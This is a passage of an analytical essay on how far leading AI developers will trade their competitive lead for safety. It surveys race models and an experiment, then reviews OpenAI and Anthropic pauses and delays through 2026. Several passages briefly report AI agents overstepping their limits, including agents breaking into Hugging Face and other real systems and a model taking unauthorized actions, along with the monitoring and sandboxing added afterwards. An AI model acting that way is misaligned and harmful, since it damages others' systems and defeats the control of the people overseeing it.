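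Risk compensation can also be partial, as in NASCAR, where drivers crashed more often but were still much safer overall. But drivers can see how well a restraint works, while AI developers may have to rely on research that contains the undetected errors Bowkis and colleagues describe. A company that speeds up because of a safety improvement that isn't real ends up with more risk than it started with. A waiting period or a cap on research compute would limit how much a company could speed up in response to a safety improvement, even if it was wrong about how safe its models were.

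## What race models and experiments predict a leader will pay

Applying the inequality T ≤ w × L requires a value for w, the share of its lead that a leading developer will spend on safety. Race models are attempts to derive w from what developers want and what they know about each other. They represent developers as players in a game, and solving them means finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player would gain by changing only its own choice.

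### The leader's safety depends on its margin

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

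A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which extends the model, suggests that companies might have a low e because coming first may bring only a modest advantage, or because a disaster may threaten the wider economy they all care about.

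Suppose that every team's capability is public and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by going below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth just under s − Δ, its chance of avoiding a disaster. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up will therefore undercut the leader if

s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ / e

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses

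s = Δ / e

or complete safety if Δ is at least as large as e.

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, for example, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and has a 60 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If it chose 0.6 instead, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.4, for an expected payoff of just under 0.4, compared with 0.3 from losing. The leader could choose complete safety and still win if the gap grew to 0.5 or enmity fell to 0.2.

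The result also works in months. Complete safety costs one unit of capability in the model. If that unit represents T months of progress, a lead of L months is L / T units, and

s = L / (e × T)

The leader pays the whole tax if T ≤ L / e, which is the usual inequality with w = 1 / e. Since e is at most 1, the leader is willing to spend at least its entire lead. It can sometimes spend more, because the runner-up also values safety and won't give it all up to win.

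At e = 1, the hypothetical company with a 10-month lead would spend the full 4 months on safety if the tax were 4 months. If the tax were 40 months, it would spend its entire lead and get a quarter of the way to complete safety. If Anthropic were 5 months ahead of OpenAI, the top of the plausible range, and complete safety took 12 months, Anthropic would reach a safety level of 0.42 at e = 1 and 0.83 at e = 0.5.

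These figures are probably too favorable to the leader. In the model, a team that wins by a day does as well as one that wins by a year. A real company that uses up its whole lead may lose customers and has no lead left for its next model, so a w below 1 is more realistic.

### More teams and less information

Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners. The average gap between the best two of n teams is μ / (n + 1), so when there are more teams, the leader usually has a smaller lead to give up for safety.

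They also compared public capabilities with two other cases. In one, each team knows only its own capability. In the other, teams know no one's capability, including their own, so each has a 1 in n chance of winning. If a team in this last case cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε / μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e. But the cut also adds a risk of disaster of ε in the 1 in n cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ / (e × n).

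With μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster, in per cent:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0 | 19 | 23 |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0 | 33 | 42 |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20 | 44 | 45 |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60 | 67 | 67 |

Information is harmful here because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Extra teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability, because weak teams take the risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

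### Buying safety with compute

In Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, capability isn't a matter of luck. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance, p, and safety, s:

p = B × (compute for performance)^β

s = A × (compute for safety)^α × p^(−θ)

A and B describe how productive the developer is at each kind of work. The developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, so a weaker developer can still win. The variable s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so an s of 9 means a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one.

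Jensen and colleagues use θ to represent the safety tax. A high θ means safety becomes much harder as performance improves. If θ is negative, better performance makes safety easier. This might happen in markets where only safe products sell, such as the market for self-driving cars.

If a developer doubles both kinds of compute, the odds of avoiding a disaster, s, change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both ½, the odds rise by 19 per cent when θ is ½ but fall by 29 per cent when θ is 2. For identical developers, cheaper compute therefore increases safety only if θ is below α / β. Above that level, the extra compute they buy makes their systems powerful faster than it makes them safe.

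A subsidy in this model gives one developer cheaper compute, which it can use for performance or safety. A large enough subsidy can bring the risk of disaster arbitrarily close to zero, because rivals can no longer compete and the recipient can concentrate on safety. This holds only if performance has no value beyond winning. A smaller subsidy can raise the risk by making the rival put less into safety to keep up. When θ is high, subsidising the more productive developer is safer than subsidising the weaker one, but in Jensen and colleagues' example, giving no subsidy was safer than either.

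Helping the more careful developer can also backfire. It reliably improves safety if that developer thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does, and if only the winner can cause a disaster. When their views differ only slightly, it often reduces safety. If "careful" means dreading a disaster more, it may be safer to subsidise the reckless developer, who would otherwise respond to falling behind by cutting safety. These results count against simply helping the most careful company get ahead. However, Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model for many sets of numbers, and did not prove them mathematically.

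In Armstrong and colleagues' older model, the leader always becomes safer as its lead grows, but in Jensen and colleagues' model, a small lead can make the outcome more dangerous. The results differ mainly because the leader always wins in the older model, so a desperate runner-up never gets to build its unsafe system.

### How competition changes the speed of development

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms devote a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in "doom". Beyond a critical number of firms, achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them, but they race anyway. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part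 in the race, so it may as well try to win.

More resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner. When there are few firms, more resources can also make AGI safer, because each firm can increase both safety and speed. Above the critical number of firms, more resources make it less safe.

Polborn (2025), one of the same economists, reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors. In this model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and further competitors make everyone less reckless. All players choose the same level of activity, and only the most reckless player determines which levels can last. Whether more rivals mean more danger, as is commonly believed, therefore depends on how the race works.

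*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the size of the effect of racing, using the same 18-month scenario as Gan's model of compute allocation. Three identical labs each choose how much of their compute to use for capability research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Half of the industry's value is a prize for one winner, and a lab is more likely to win it by arriving earlier. A lab a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning the prize, compared with 33 per cent if all three are level.

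In this model, a month's delay reduces a lab's expected value by about 2.75 per cent. Waiting longer for its money accounts for 0.25 per cent, and worse odds of winning the prize account for the other 2.5. The lab counts only the reduction in its own risk of losing everything, not the losses its rivals avoid, so it ignores two thirds of the benefit of slowing down. The delay is therefore worthwhile to the lab only if the safety benefit to the industry is at least three times the lab's loss. If a common rule delayed all three labs, their odds would not change, so the benefit would only have to cover the 0.25 per cent lost by waiting.

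| Situation | Compute for research, per cent | Length of the period, months | Chance of catastrophe, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11 | 28 | 53 |
| Three racing labs | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| Four racing labs | 95 | 15 | 81 |
| Three labs, no reward for arriving first | 0.33 | 55 | 12 |
| Common rule for three labs | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7 | 30 | 47 |

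Racing adds 69 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe compared with the common rule. The share of this increase that comes from the contest for the prize depends on the order of the calculation. It is 91 per cent if Gan removes the contest first, but only 39 per cent if Gan first makes each lab count all the danger from its own research. The average of the two orders is 65 per cent, or 44 per cent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75.

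Gan assumed that the labs put half their compute into research and set the strength of the contest to match, so these numbers don't measure how strongly real companies respond to competition. With a contest half as strong, the labs would put 8 per cent into research and the chance of catastrophe would be 49 per cent.

The model does give a reason to expect some risk compensation. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive and the labs kept to their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. In the model, they instead raise research from 50 to 61 per cent of compute, and the chance falls only to 66 per cent. For a similar reason, Gan does not expect the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, to slow the race. The accord requires safety controls and audits but leaves each company free to choose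 its speed.

The models also differ on how rivals respond when one company slows down. UChicago Harris reports that, in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, competitors should slow down too if one company credibly commits to moving more cautiously. In Gan's model, rivals only partly match the company's restraint, and a small amount of restraint can make them speed up if the prize is small compared with what they would keep anyway. A leader that slows down alone therefore can't count on its rivals slowing down enough to preserve its lead.

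### When a leader would pause

Real developers can change their pace as they go. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can race, slow down or pause at any time. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research or society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed, g, that is a fraction of the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

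Each firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on λ, a measure of the danger from racing on from the threshold:

| Danger from racing | What can last | Range if α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing | Below 0.5 |
| λ between the two limits | Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not a race that continues in all circumstances | Above 1 |

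In Fudenberg and Koh's example with λ = 0.9, two firms level at the threshold would each be about 16 per cent better off if both paced themselves than if both raced. But if either expects the other to race regardless, it will race too. A leader that slowed down until such a rival caught up, then resumed racing, would lose only about 1.5 per cent of its expected profits compared with racing from the start, but it would gain nothing lasting in return.

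When the firms manage to pace themselves, a leader a little above the threshold typically pauses while its rival keeps racing. Once the two are level and safety has caught up, both advance at the same speed as the threshold. The leader gives up its whole lead, so w is 1. If the threshold is too far behind, the leader never pauses and w is 0, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and the systems it had already built would remain dangerous in the meantime.

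Fudenberg and Koh's model and Armstrong and colleagues' model both predict that a leader may spend its entire lead on safety when adequate safety is within reach. Their predictions differ when the tax is far larger than the lead. For example, a hypothetical company with a 10-month lead and a 40-month tax would do 10 months of safety work in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because partial safety still reduces the risk, but would race on without doing any in Fudenberg and Koh's.

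Secrecy also has different effects in the two models. Fudenberg and Koh added a delay between building a model and releasing it, during which the rival can't see it. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing lasts only if this delay is short enough, because a firm can otherwise build a large secret lead before its rival reacts. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose only once, so they can use information to judge how close the race is but can't respond to cheating. AI developers make such choices repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is more relevant to them. A secret lead is also a realistic concern, since leading developers have unreleased models more capable than their public ones.

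### An experiment with paid volunteers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyses 2,888 decisions by 338 people, recruited online, in 172 pairs. Each person played a company racing to develop a technology and chose between Safe and Unsafe in every round. Safe moved the company forward 1 step and Unsafe moved it 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

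The company that had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. Each company also earned between 0.6 and 2.4 points per round, and earned more by choosing Unsafe. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

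A single Unsafe choice could be very profitable. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 per cent, two players who always chose Safe would tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them chose Unsafe once, that player would win 110.4 points but face a 6.7 per cent chance of losing them, for an average of 103 points.

People chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would behave more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. The findings about who was ahead are weaker evidence because they come from analyses that were not planned in advance.

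The clearest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. Among players who had chosen Safe in the previous round, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high when the opponent had chosen Unsafe as when both had chosen Safe. This corresponds to a rise from 50 to about 65 per cent for a player otherwise equally likely to choose either.

Leaders and laggards differed less than the paper's title suggests. Across all situations, being a step further ahead did not significantly change a player's chance of choosing Unsafe. After both players had chosen Safe, being a step further ahead lowered a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 43 per cent. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant when the analysis left out each person's first choice (p = 0.113). After a player had chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, being a step further ahead was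 instead associated with a slightly higher chance of choosing Unsafe again, about 54 per cent rather than 50.

Winners also chose Unsafe more often than losers, partly because Unsafe moved them forward faster. A company that gets ahead by taking risks may therefore be unlikely to become careful once it leads. But a 20-minute online session played for small sums is weak evidence of how an AI company would behave. The setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, while an AI catastrophe could hurt everyone.

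### What happens if there isn't one winner

In most of the models, developers acting separately take more risk than they would choose together, and they become more careful when winning matters less. Their caution therefore depends a lot on how much more the winner gets than everyone else.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, shows how bad an all-or-nothing race can be. Suppose the first company to deploy AGI has an 80 per cent chance of winning 100 and a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in which everyone loses 1,000. Deploying first is worth −120 on average. If the rival deploys first, the company faces the same risk with no chance of the prize, which is worth −200. Deploying first is therefore better by 80, and the difference would be the same if the loss from a catastrophe were 10,000.

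This "cancellation" holds only if the rival will deploy anyway and is just as dangerous. If the rival would also wait, waiting avoids the catastrophe, which is why more danger can encourage restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model but not in Tan's. Tan's result also depends on the loser getting almost nothing. Tan finds that sharing enough of the prize, or making the company that causes the harm pay enough for it, removes the incentive to deploy at a loss.

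So far AI has had no single winner. The lead has changed hands repeatedly, and companies that lost it are still competing at the frontier. That suggests enmity is fairly low and leaders are correspondingly willing to accept the alignment tax. This could change if one company's AI began improving itself too fast for anyone to catch up. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the benefits of racing may be overestimated and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. If so, a developer that believes there will be a single winner could set off the dangerous race even if the prize is much smaller than it thinks.

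The predicted level of safety also depends on how the winner is determined. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with even the smallest advantage wins, so two equally capable teams end up with no safety. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* examines another simple model, in which two players with equal resources divide them between safety and capabilities, and attributes the resulting race to cut safety to unrealistic assumptions. A developer has much less reason to make a small cut in safety if the cut only slightly improves its chances of winning.

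### What happens if developers disagree about the risk

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every team knows exactly how dangerous each safety level is. Real developers disagree about the danger, and a single optimistic developer can make the leader less safe.

In the earlier example, a leader with a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 chose a safety level of 0.4. If the runner-up thinks every risk of disaster is half its true size, it will undercut the leader whenever it can. At a safety level of 0.2, for instance, it expects a 40 per cent chance of disaster when the real chance is 80. The leader is then secure only at 0.2 or below, where the runner-up can't win even with no precautions. The chance of disaster therefore rises from 60 to 80 per cent, even though the leader judges the risk correctly.

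How much safety the leader chooses therefore depends partly on what its rival believes. In this example, evidence that convinced both companies of the danger could double the leader's safety level without changing its lead or the cost of safety.

### What happens if safety doesn't slow a developer down

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every increase in safety reduces progress by the same amount. Jensen and colleagues allow a negative θ, and some experiments with safety training have found little or no loss of performance. Customers who prefer safer products could reduce the tax further. If complete safety took only three weeks, even a leader with a three-week lead and an enmity of 1 could achieve it without falling behind. The models' worst results therefore apply only if the tax is large compared with the lead, as it may well be for far more capable AI.

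In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms cannot affect how fast the safety threshold rises. In practice, a leader can use its staff and chips to speed up safety research, and judging by the model, this would help sustain restraint. With a constant level of danger above the threshold, α = 2 and β = 1, doubling the speed of safety progress from a quarter to half of the firms' top speed lowers the danger needed to sustain pacing from 0.75 to 0.5. At a danger of 0.6, two firms that are level with each other could then pace themselves, where before they could only race.

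## What leading AI companies have paid since 2023

Companies' actual decisions are better evidence than race models about w, the share of its lead that a developer will give up for safety. In some models the leader gives up its whole lead, and in others it gives up none. If a company accepts a delay of T months for safety while it is L months ahead, its w is at least T / L. A refusal is harder to interpret, because the company may have thought the extra safety unnecessary.

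OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed more of these decisions than other frontier developers. The main ones are:

| When | Company and its position | Cost accepted or avoided | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2022 – Mar 2023 | OpenAI, clearly ahead | Released GPT-4 about seven months after training it | Safety testing, and fear of speeding up a race |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic, close to OpenAI | Dropped its promise to pause alone | A lone pause would not help if rivals carried on |
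| From Apr 2026 | Anthropic, ahead | Moved about 150 product engineers | Security |
| Jun 2026 | Anthropic, briefly the clear leader | Called for a joint slowdown but did not pause | AI that improves itself could outpace society |
| Aug 2026 | OpenAI, behind in revenue | Paused some training for two weeks and put its largest run on hold | Safeguards had to keep up with capabilities |
| Jul – Sep 2026 | Anthropic, ahead in revenue | Paused riskier training for several weeks | Time to add monitoring and secure its test systems |
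| Nov 2026 | Anthropic, 0–5 months ahead of OpenAI | Delayed its next model by at least six weeks, moved over 100 staff, held back releases | A higher standard of security and alignment |

### Seven months with GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. In GPT-4's system card, OpenAI reported spending eight months on safety research, risk assessment and revision. In the launch announcement, it described six months of alignment work. The eight months must include some work done before training ended.

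OpenAI was far enough ahead to wait seven months before releasing GPT-4 and still keep its lead. No rival released a clearly comparable model until about a year after the launch, so OpenAI's lead at the end of training was roughly 18 months, and the wait used up about 40 per cent of it. But OpenAI couldn't have known how long its lead would last. The wait also delayed sales much more than research. OpenAI's own staff had the model throughout, and Microsoft was running GPT-4 in its Bing search engine by early February.

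OpenAI also worried that the launch would make rivals hurry, and gave this as one reason for waiting so long. Forecasters it had recruited predicted that waiting another six months would reduce this risk, but OpenAI launched without the further delay.

### Promises that depend on rivals

From 2023, the leading companies wrote policies on what they would do as their models became more dangerous. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed it to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control it. But the 2024 version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer reached the same danger level without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. In 2025, OpenAI added a similar clause to its policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI could relax its safeguards only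 if this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it would have to say so publicly and remain more careful than the other developer.

Under such clauses, a company is firmly committed to bearing the alignment tax only when its rivals bear it too, which is when doing so reduces its lead least. The usual defence is that one more dangerous model adds little risk once a reckless company has released the first. This is fairly convincing for misuse, since a terrorist needs only one model, but weaker for misalignment, because each misaligned system might cause a catastrophe of its own. If two such systems each have an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the second raises the total risk from 10 to 19 per cent.

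In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. Kaplan told Time magazine that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping model training while competitors continued. The new policy still provides for delay if Anthropic is ahead and considers the risk of catastrophe significant, but only until it loses that lead.

This comes close to making T ≤ w × L company policy. Anthropic is in principle willing to give up some or all of its lead for safety, but not to fall behind. In practice, the company itself decides whether it has a significant lead and whether the risk is high enough. American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the condition may seldom apply.

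### What Anthropic did while it was ahead

Anthropic had its best opportunity to slow down in the spring of 2026. It held Claude Mythos Preview back from general release in April and didn't release a version with safeguards, Claude Fable 5, to the public until 9 June. The delay cost Anthropic perhaps two months of sales of its best model. Research lost little time, because Anthropic's own staff could use the model and the safeguards were against misuse. Anthropic also began moving product engineers to security work in April, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). It took both steps before that summer's incidents, in which AI agents attacked real computer systems.

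On 5 June, Anthropic published a paper calling on frontier developers to slow down together, warning that recursive self-improvement might move too fast for society to control the dangers. The paper did not commit Anthropic to pausing alone. Four days later the company released Fable 5, which came first on all the main benchmarks and briefly put Anthropic well ahead of its rivals' public models, according to a timeline by The Next Web. Continuing did not break Anthropic's new policy, because the company judged the risk from its own models to be low.

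Three days later, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. Those 19 days were expensive, but they are not evidence about w, because Anthropic had no choice.

A company can care a great deal about safety and still decide not to slow down. One reader of StanislavKrym's post about Anthropic imagined a company that expects an 80 per cent chance of a good outcome if it builds powerful AI quickly, and 60 per cent if a rival does. Suppose that slowing down would raise its own figure to 90 per cent, but would also create a probability q that the rival gets there first. Slowing down is better only if

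0.9 × (1 − q) + 0.6 × q > 0.8

which means that q must be below one third. If the company trusted its rival more, and put the rival's figure at 75 per cent, it would accept any q up to two thirds. A low opinion of competitors therefore lowers w, much as enmity does in race models. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company they thought would be more careful, so its opinion of at least one competitor is probably not high.

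### After the break-ins

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own. Anthropic had switched off its models' normal cyber safeguards for testing, and in one case an outside company had misconfigured the test system, which let the model reach the internet.

Employees of the frontier companies issued a joint statement that month, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 people have signed. It describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace. They include Amodei and Kaplan from Anthropic, Pachocki from OpenAI and Shane Legg from Google DeepMind. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

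The signatories have seen these decisions from inside, and several of them make the decisions, so the statement is good evidence that w is well below what they would like. Signing it is also convenient for a chief executive, because blaming competition for the pace of development avoids having to explain why the company isn't slowing down anyway. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement within hours, and both disclosed pauses within about six weeks of the incidents.

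#### OpenAI's two weeks

OpenAI acted first, delaying its unreleased model Astra because it could carry out cyberattacks, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had also suspended research in which models ran code or used the internet, and much of the work involving Astra had not resumed.

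Fortune (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, and quoted the company's explanation that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* lists the Hugging Face incident as the first of two developments that added urgency to its safety work. The other was preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities in the Preparedness Framework, at which OpenAI had already promised to pause development. This is the clearest case of a company promising in advance to sacrifice progress for safety and then keeping its promise, although the break-in makes it impossible to know whether the promise alone would have led to the pause. OpenAI also said it would revise the framework.

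OpenAI's financial position was uncomfortable. The Chinese business journalist 刘 (2026) reported in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that its revenue was $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, against more than $11.5 billion for Anthropic, that its operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion in three months, and that some investors were disappointed. OpenAI may have been level or ahead in capability, since Astra later set a record on Epoch AI's index.

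OpenAI had launched Astra by 11 September, at most five weeks after announcing the delay, though Altman had said that the pause would also affect later releases. Monitoring may set OpenAI back more than the two-week pause did. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) reports an estimate that the new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the compute used to run the models being monitored. If that overhead applied to all of OpenAI's training, it would cut about a month from the company's lead over a rival whose effective compute grows tenfold a year. The actual loss is smaller because OpenAI requires the monitoring only for some kinds of training and testing.

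#### Anthropic's several weeks

Around the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused some training (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). It stopped outside cyber tests of its unreleased models, briefly stopped its own tests, and suspended the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of the training had resumed by the time of the announcement. Anthropic told Axios that it had needed time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the sealed-off systems in which it trains and tests agents.

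The company also said that, during the staff transfers, product teams stopped developing new features and some pretraining researchers worked on safeguards and security. Each reassigned team had to meet set security standards before returning to its old work. Moving product engineers loses a company customers more than it slows research, but moving pretraining researchers probably slows work on its next model.

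Both pauses came after the damage had occurred. "Roon", a popular commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, called them a possible success for the employees' statement but hoped companies would act proactively next time. Former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Nolan that ad hoc decisions to slow down were a good first step, but that companies needed predictable, verifiable ways to pace development. He also thought serious preventive controls were still missing.

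### The November delay

Anthropic gave up more the next time, and Amodei said that no incident or credible fear of one had prompted it. It postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) lists the other measures. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, which delayed some launches. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability leads. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on better ones.

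The AI Futures Project expects the late training run to set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, so the staff transfers may well slow Anthropic more. A transfer of senior capability researchers is also harder to fake than a training delay, because outsiders can't see the training schedule.

A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that OpenAI had taken a similar step with its own next flagship model (Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*). If the two delays are about equally long, the two companies lose little ground to each other, but both lose ground to Google, Chinese developers and anyone else who kept going.

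The November delay was preemptive only in the narrow sense that nothing new had gone wrong. It came four months after the July incidents and about three weeks after METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had also recently announced that it had reached its own warning threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research. A company that had not seen these warning signs might not have delayed.

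### Why the companies paid

Concern for safety best explains some of these decisions. OpenAI tested GPT-4 when few governments were watching and no law required it, and Anthropic began moving engineers months before its July incidents. Neither would have happened if companies put resources into safety only when they were in trouble.

But some of this work also has commercial value. Amodei said one of the two main purposes of the six-week delay was to better protect the next model's parameters. Anthropic has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and is replacing other companies' software with its own. Theft can suddenly end a company's lead, so even a company that cared only about its lead would spend time on security.

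#### Government pressure

Senator Bernie Sanders's threat of Senate action against AI companies that didn't slow down probably didn't prompt OpenAI's decision about Astra, though TechSpot wondered how far the company had been responding to him. Sanders posted the threat on 10 August, three days after the decision became public. It might still have encouraged OpenAI to announce more on 18 August.

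Government pressure better explains the November delay. The Democrats had won both houses of Congress, and Lotz noted growing calls for new restrictions. Amodei announced the delay in an essay proposing a federal law, and presented Anthropic's measures as first steps towards following that law voluntarily. A company that expects regulation has a reason to adopt rules it can accept and then recommend them to everyone else. It would gain even more if the law made its rivals pay costs it was already paying.

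#### Reputation

ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the delay. The rise may have had other causes, but investors clearly didn't treat the delay as a disaster. The company had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut 11 days earlier, so it had plenty of money to absorb a delay.

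A good reputation is part of Anthropic's strategy. Amodei tells new employees who joined because of some responsible practice to mention it to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. If he is right, a safety measure that helps a company recruit offsets some of its cost. The strategy deliberately combines safety with self-interest, which also makes it hard for outsiders to separate the two.

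#### Delays that cost little

A company that pauses training may be giving up time it couldn't have used. Some Chinese internet users suspected that "paused for safety" could become a standard excuse for training runs that had gone badly, and 刘 pointed out that outsiders can hardly tell a safety pause from a failed run. OpenAI was also short of chips. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by September, demand for Astra had forced the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. At a staff meeting around the same time, Altman raised the possibility of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies. A company loses less by pausing training if it can sell all the chip time this frees than if its chips would sit idle.

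Anthropic's delay could likewise have been a normal gap between training runs, but one reader of StanislavKrym's post thought an employee would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement. That seems right if the pause was an outright lie, but much less so if the delay was real and happened to be convenient.

### The critics

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy group, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the signatories included Nobel and Turing prize winners. They objected that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the promise it dropped in February. Anthropic's conduct is inconsistent with its warning. The company answers that others would build such AI anyway,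 less carefully. In his November essay, Amodei calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable", but commits Anthropic to stop if it ever comes to believe that nobody can build AI safely.

The media scholar Dave Karpf thinks that Amodei is sincere but that his concern comes second to his commercial ambitions. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), published in September, argued that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way, and that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay going public. The February change supports the point about revision. Since then, Anthropic has given outside evaluators access like that of employees and delayed its next model, but it did not delay the share sale. Karpf also doubted that such evaluators could stay independent of a company they might want to work for, and admitting them doesn't resolve that doubt.

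Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed decisions that seemed to contradict Anthropic's claims, including $500 billion of compute deals, heavy spending on automating AI research, and a second, weaker safety framework with no binding rules on using models inside the company. He also listed Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". That comment matters for w, because a company that believes this will rarely give up its last month of lead. Amodei's own essay is milder, conceding in a footnote that a company can influence its rivals without being in first place, only less powerfully.

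Amodei replied to Calvin, and Mowshowitz published the exchange. Amodei said the compute deals and research spending were ordinary business and predated his call for a slower pace. He defended the February change and the second framework as necessary for flexibility, but agreed that Anthropic could have handled some other items better, including the remark about second place. He also listed costly choices Anthropic had made, including delaying Mythos, using strict filters against biological weapons, supporting a California AI safety law and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Most of these concern misuse or politics, so they are better evidence that Anthropic will lose money for a principle than that it will pay for alignment.

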